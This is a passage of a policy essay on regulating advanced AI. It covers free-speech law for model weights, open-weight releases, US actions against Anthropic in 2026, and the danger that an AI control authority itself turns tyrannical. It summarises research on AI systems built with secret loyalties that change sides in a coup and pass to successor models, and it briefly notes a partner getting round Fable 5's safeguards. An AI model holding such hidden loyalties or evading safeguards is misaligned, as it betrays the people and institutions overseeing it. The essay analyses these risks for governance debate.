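Rozenshtein agrees about weights. People can read source code, but even an expert can't look at billions of numbers and understand what they mean. Weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. They also convey information about themselves, but almost anything does that, so it isn't enough for them to count as speech. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who joked that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank.

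Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct rather than speech. By contrast, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned in comments to the US government that officials might have to tailor any limits on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

The closest recent case concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give computer code for 3D-printing a firearm to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, challenged the law and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Ann Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not protect "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use".

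Under the ruling, code that expresses something could still be protected as speech. The company lost because it had not given enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August the company and a gun-rights group asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation, 2026). The Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

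Even if weights aren't speech, what a model writes may be. The first court to face this question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and the parties later settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs deserve protection, partly because restricting them would affect what people can read as well as what companies can sell. A law against models that explain how to make a biological weapon is much easier to defend than one against models that criticise the government, which would be plainly unconstitutional.

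The Supreme Court has accepted some limits on speech for security reasons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let the government bar a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, because the training could free the groups' resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think officials could make a similar argument about a model that helps people build biological weapons, but they think some courts may find the risk of losing control of an AI too speculative.

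If the First Amendment covers weights, a licensing system could still be constitutional. It would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a court, and the government would have to justify every refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends including these protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, since they would also make it harder for officials to refuse a company a licence just because they disliked it.

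### Human rights law

International human rights law allows prior restraint more readily. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information across borders. Governments may limit this freedom for purposes such as national security and public health, but they must set out the limits in law and show that those limits are necessary. A ban on publishing designs for pandemic viruses could probably meet this standard, but a vague ban on AI research might not, especially if limits on chips would be enough to achieve the same purpose.

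A second treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, requires governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. Of the two countries that would lead the AI agreement, the United States has ratified only the first treaty and China only the second.

### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

A restriction can be legal and still be a bad idea. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of extraordinary government intervention: it is precautionary, acting on harms that people expect but haven't seen; it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm; and it bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency order. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the reasons for it should be.

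| Measure | Is it precautionary? | Does it burden people who did no harm? | Does it bypass normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Partly, since it delays all strong models but stops only those that fail | Yes, mainly a few large developers | Not if legislators require it |
| Ban on open weights | Yes | Yes, including everyone who uses open models | It could, if officials used export orders |
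| Ban on research | Yes, even more so | Yes, thousands of researchers and their students | Not at first, but officials could widen it later |

Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing a light burden. A ban on open weights is much more burdensome because it takes useful tools away from many people to stop a few.

The American government has already used a measure with the third mark. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The order was an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government published nothing about it in its official register, so outsiders had little chance to object. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight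 Models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

Export rules also generally exempt software that its developer has already published. A company that keeps its model weights private may therefore face stricter controls than one that publishes them, which is the opposite of what a government worried about misuse should want.

Elected legislators would have more say over the research ban than one might expect, since the US Senate would have to approve the treaty and Congress would have to pass the penalties. But the treaty's officials could then expand the list of forbidden research without another vote in Congress. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring their own approval for every expansion.

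The three marks don't determine whether a measure is justified. Drug companies have to test new medicines before selling them, even if their products have never harmed anyone, and most people accept this. The marks also don't measure how bad the harm would be or whether anyone could undo it. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would probably kill everyone could agree that a research ban is extraordinary and still support it, while someone who thinks this very unlikely should find the ban far too restrictive.

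### The case for open release

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an influential early case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire. A model is a general-purpose tool, so its developer can't foresee everything people will do with it. In Howard's view, governments should therefore regulate harmful uses and let society use the technology to defend itself. Howard also feared that licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations that kept full access.

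More recent defenders of open models also have practical evidence. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes what happened after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with closed models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

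The same month, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter against cutting American start-ups off from open models. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used such models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed another letter praising openness as a possible path to safety.

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that many of the large companies that backed openness also profit from it. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt them. Yet OpenAI had publicly signed a letter opposing regulation of open weights. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but legislators shouldn't treat either side as a neutral adviser.

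The main reply to Howard is that nobody can recall published weights. If a model turns out to help people make a virus, its developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. Punishing harmful use also works badly for a pandemic, because the punishment comes after people have died.

If each new open model had an independent 1 per cent chance of having a catastrophic ability that nobody had noticed, the chance that at least one of 20 releases had one would be about 18 per cent. Testing that caught 80 per cent of these cases before release would reduce that chance to about 4 per cent. It would also delay every model, including the harmless ones. Testers would first have to remove each model's refusals, since users can remove them too.

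A government can restrict dangerous releases without banning open weights altogether. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let developers publish weights if they could reasonably rule out extremely dangerous abilities. Otherwise, they would have had to meet safety requirements that an open model probably couldn't satisfy. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* compares such a rule to a dry-season ban on fires, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

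This compromise is better than banning all open weights or none, as long as the tests work. But it binds only developers the government can reach, and Chinese developers make the strongest open models.

### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They want the government to ban these models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

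The chairmen found that such models are already widespread. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. Price is a large part of the appeal. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests might miss problems, but this is true of any AI system. DoorDash, another company the chairmen examined, already treats its models' output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

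These proposals raise few free-speech problems, because a government can choose what software it buys. A ban on private use would be much harder to justify and define. For instance, it is unclear whether such a ban would cover Cursor's model, which an American company developed from Chinese weights.

The report's proposals would also do little to make dangerous AI rarer. Garbarino and Moolenaar worry mainly about spying, sabotage and dependence on China, and they want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models. That might make American companies more secure, but a terrorist could download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and nobody could recall either one.

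## Could the controller become the greater danger?

An authority able to stop every unsafe AI could also suppress its rivals. To find and close a hidden data centre, it would need inspectors, informants and control over chips, and it could use all of these against an opposition party or a newspaper. If only the authority is allowed to run the most powerful systems, nobody else may be able to resist it. Its powers would also pass to later leaders, who may be less trustworthy than the people its proponents usually imagine in charge.

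Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the government could forbid any experiment that might reveal a better way to live. The Cato Institute argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not move abroad to escape them.

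### Why tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people think and behave, could last. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Poor results had not forced them to change, since both regimes were very secure even while they were starving millions of people.

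Caplan thinks many of these leaders lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea does, but it then learns less, falls behind, and may become too weak to defend itself. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it, and its officials would have no direct evidence that anything better was possible.

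Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His guess was 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are one economist's guesses from 2008, and the proposed AI treaties would leave the world's countries in place. But the treaties would weaken some of the protection Caplan describes, because a country that thought the rules were a mistake could not ignore them and show everyone else a better result.

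Caplan also expected technology to help future tyrants. He worried less about better surveillance than about anything that solved the problem of succession, such as drugs that kept a dictator alive indefinitely or brain scans that exposed secret doubters in the ruling party. He did not discuss AI here, but it might solve the same problem more easily. An AI that enforced a dead leader's wishes would not age, and nobody abroad could persuade it to abandon them unless its designers had left that possible.

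### AI in place of soldiers and officials

Even the worst rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. It might have succeeded if its leaders had commanded machines that always obeyed.

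*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways that AI could help a small group take power. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems that seemed to serve the law would change sides at the crucial moment. A few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

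A secret loyalty is especially worrying because AI now helps to build its successors. A model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the next model, and an army that bought its AI from the developer might never find out. Davidson and colleagues want developers to let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, to share access to the most powerful capabilities among several institutions, and to train AI to refuse to help with a coup.

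Controlling AI could make a coup harder or easier. Inspectors who already visit every large developer could also look for secret loyalties. But if a treaty allowed only one project to build advanced AI, the people running it would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Caplan doubted that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to dominate the world, because others would copy it too soon. The best open-weight models are currently only months behind the best closed ones, which supports him. A successful ban on copying would remove this protection.

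### Seizure, drift, capture and error

A control agency could become dangerous in several ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

A faction could seize the controller. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup included the head of the KGB and the defence minister, whose jobs were to protect the state. Bostrom mentions that at one point they held all three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. People who wanted to seize an AI agency would probably work for it or supervise it too, so security against outsiders would not help much.

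An institution's purpose can drift without anyone planning it. In Caplan's account, the founders of totalitarian movements mostly believed in what they were doing and often described their brutality as temporary. Over time, their successors cared less about transforming society and more about staying in power. An agency founded to prevent superintelligence might drift less dramatically, using its powers first against tax fraud, then against leaks, and then against the journalists who published them.

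Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and it admitted no new major carrier in four decades. The existing airlines liked this arrangement, which made passengers pay higher fares. AI licensing could easily protect existing companies in the same way, because only large companies can afford to spend years proving that a model is safe, and their experts know more than the officials do. Such protection would probably not produce a tyranny by itself, but it would leave fewer companies, which would be easier for a tyrant to control.

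Finally, even an honest and independent authority can be wrong. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao's government imposed its farming and industrial policies on the whole of China, and about 30 million people starved. Caplan explains that officials in such a system are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Mao's policies applied only to China, but if a world authority banned the research that would have solved alignment, no country would be free to continue it and prove the authority wrong.

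### The American government and Anthropic

Two disputes in 2026 show how much power one government already has over an AI company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They then failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose.

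In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon began removing Claude from its own systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do things the contract allowed. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

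The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government, finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law 2–1. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

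The Pentagon's worry is partly reasonable, because an army cannot easily depend on a supplier that might disable its equipment, and nobody elected Anthropic to set military policy. But the two disputed uses are also among those that would most help a ruler do without people who might refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues want AI that refuses to help with a coup, but a government that treats built-in refusals as a security risk gives developers a reason to sell it AI that never refuses.

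The other dispute began on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if foreigners used either model without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence might use, but did not explain in the letter why these models needed to be restricted.

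The government's explanation was that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which could give users the hacking ability of Mythos. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon sells its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its involvement is weak evidence that a competitor had captured the regulator.

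In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. It said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic argued that treating every company this way would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

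The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

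None of this is tyranny, since the government withdrew the order within three weeks and may have had evidence that it could not publish. No public evidence shows that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute, although the suspicion is understandable. But the episode shows how quickly emergency powers can grow. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models. Ten days later the government imposed a licence, and by the end of the month it had a say in future releases. Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that decisions like these can add up to a set of rules before anyone has deliberately defined one.

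### Would people be freer without control?

The strongest reply is that leaving AI uncontrolled also concentrates power. A company or government that wins the race to superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else without any treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but think the risk is greater on the present course. They list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of more advanced AI, and a halt would keep that AI from tyrants as well as from everyone else.

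This argument is persuasive about the most extreme dangers, but less so about ordinary repression. A dictator who wants an army of machines needs better AI than exists now, and the treaty would forbid anyone to train it. But existing models can already read and sort a whole country's messages, and the treaty would let governments keep using them. Most AI chips would also be in sites that governments monitor, so a government that wanted to cut off its critics' access to AI would know where the chips are. The treaty's council would begin with two members, one of which is a one-party state.

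The events of June give some support to Bostrom's reply that a careful project begun in calm times may forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. The United States had no law designed for blocking a dangerous model, so officials improvised with export rules. A law that set out the evidence required, a deadline and a right of appeal would probably have led to a better decision. But such a law would not prevent a government from also using its older, cruder powers. It would also depend on a government that wanted to limit itself, and such a government is already the least likely to abuse its power.

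Caplan accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he doubts that people can tell when this is so, because many of the problems that seemed intolerable in the twentieth century turned out to be better than the cures. He is scared that exaggerated fears of doom could lead people to create a world government, which then becomes the catastrophe. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but we can't determine from it whether the fear of superintelligence is exaggerated.

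### Safeguards in an emergency

Almost everyone who wants control over advanced AI also wants limits on the controller. These limits matter most in an emergency, when frightened people are most willing to set them aside.

*Divided authority* means that no single body can act alone. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only if several independent groups give permission. Division can work even in a crisis. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences into the building and voted to end it within hours. However, commanders later testified that the president had told them to drag the members out, which they had not done. Obedient machines might have carried out the order and prevented the vote. Division also fails if one faction controls every part of the system, as the Soviet plotters did when they held all the briefcases.

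A *narrow mandate* limits an agency to one task, such as preventing large training runs. Officials under pressure tend to interpret the wording more broadly. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export controls are meant for goods, software and information that cross borders, whereas Anthropic's models stay in the United States and answer questions from abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. A mandate is much harder to expand if the agency lacks the means to do anything else. For example, inspectors who have only a register of chips cannot read people's messages, even if a minister orders them to.

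*Expiry dates* force legislators to decide again whether to keep a power. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set an expiry date of 2005 for the section that the NSA later used to collect Americans' phone records. Congress kept renewing that section until 2020, apart from a brief lapse in June 2015. Few politicians want to be blamed for an attack that follows a lapse. Expiry dates also carry a particular risk for AI, because a limit on training that lapsed at the wrong moment could allow the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

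*Courts* can overrule officials, as Judge Lin did, but they are slow and tend to defer to governments on security. The August and September rulings came about half a year after the Pentagon's designation. The export order lasted 18 days, and a company that lost its main product for that long could be in serious trouble before a judge heard the evidence. In the Second World War, the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion from the West Coast.

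Publishing inspections would let outsiders see whether an agency treats its friends and critics alike. In a crisis, officials usually ask for secrecy first, and sometimes they need it, since a report that describes a dangerous flaw helps attackers. The public learned what Lutnick's letter said from the company and journalists. Making every order public after, say, 90 days would protect most real secrets and still expose a pattern of abuse, provided the government could not extend the delay by itself.

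None of these safeguards is reliable alone, and all of them depend partly on people who are willing to say no. They should work reasonably well against drift and capture, which take years and leave evidence, but less well against a sudden seizure. Only divided authority does much about honest error, because it lets someone who disagrees stop a mistake.

### Comparing two disasters

Suppose a system of control would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent but add a 3 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. If the catastrophe counts as one unit of harm and the tyranny as *t* units, the expected harm is 0.10 without control and 0.04 + 0.03*t* with it. Control is therefore worth having only if *t* is below 2, that is, if the tyranny would be less than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

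Other guesses give very different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe without control | Chance with control | Added chance of tyranny | Control is worth it if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3% | 2 times as bad |
| 10% | 4% | 0.5% | 12 times as bad |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 0.67 times as bad |
| 20% | 8% | 3% | 4 times as bad |
| 2% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.4 times as bad |
| 10% | 4% | 24.9% | 0.24 times as bad |

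The last row takes the added chance of tyranny from the gap between Caplan's guesses for a world that keeps its present number of countries and a world with only one. On those numbers, hardly anyone should accept a world government in exchange for AI safety. But if Scher and colleagues are right that their treaty would reduce the risk of tyranny, the added chance is negative, and control is worth having however bad tyranny is.

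Nobody can measure any of these quantities. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. The rest gave a lower chance, and none of them had past cases of superintelligence to base an estimate on. The chance of tyranny is just as uncertain, because there has never been a world government or an AI control agency. Caplan defends such guesses anyway. He thinks stating them makes disagreements clearer, and that being hard to measure doesn't make a danger less serious.

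The value of *t* depends on what people count as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe means ten million deaths, a tyranny lasting a thousand years would surely be more than twice as bad, since the Great Leap Forward alone killed about three times that many people. If it means extinction, most people would probably put *t* below 1, because a tyranny, unlike extinction, might eventually end. Caplan, however, suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

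The comparison is more useful for choosing between kinds of control than for deciding whether to have any. Imagine a modest system, perhaps compulsory tests and a register of chips, that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 6 per cent and adds a 0.5 per cent chance of tyranny. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the expected harm is 0.065 with the modest system and 0.07 with the stricter one, so the modest system is slightly better, although both are much better than no control. Moving from modest to strict control removes another 2 points of catastrophe risk but adds 2.5 points of tyranny risk, which is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than 0.8 times as bad as catastrophe. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why people who support strict control need to justify each additional power separately.
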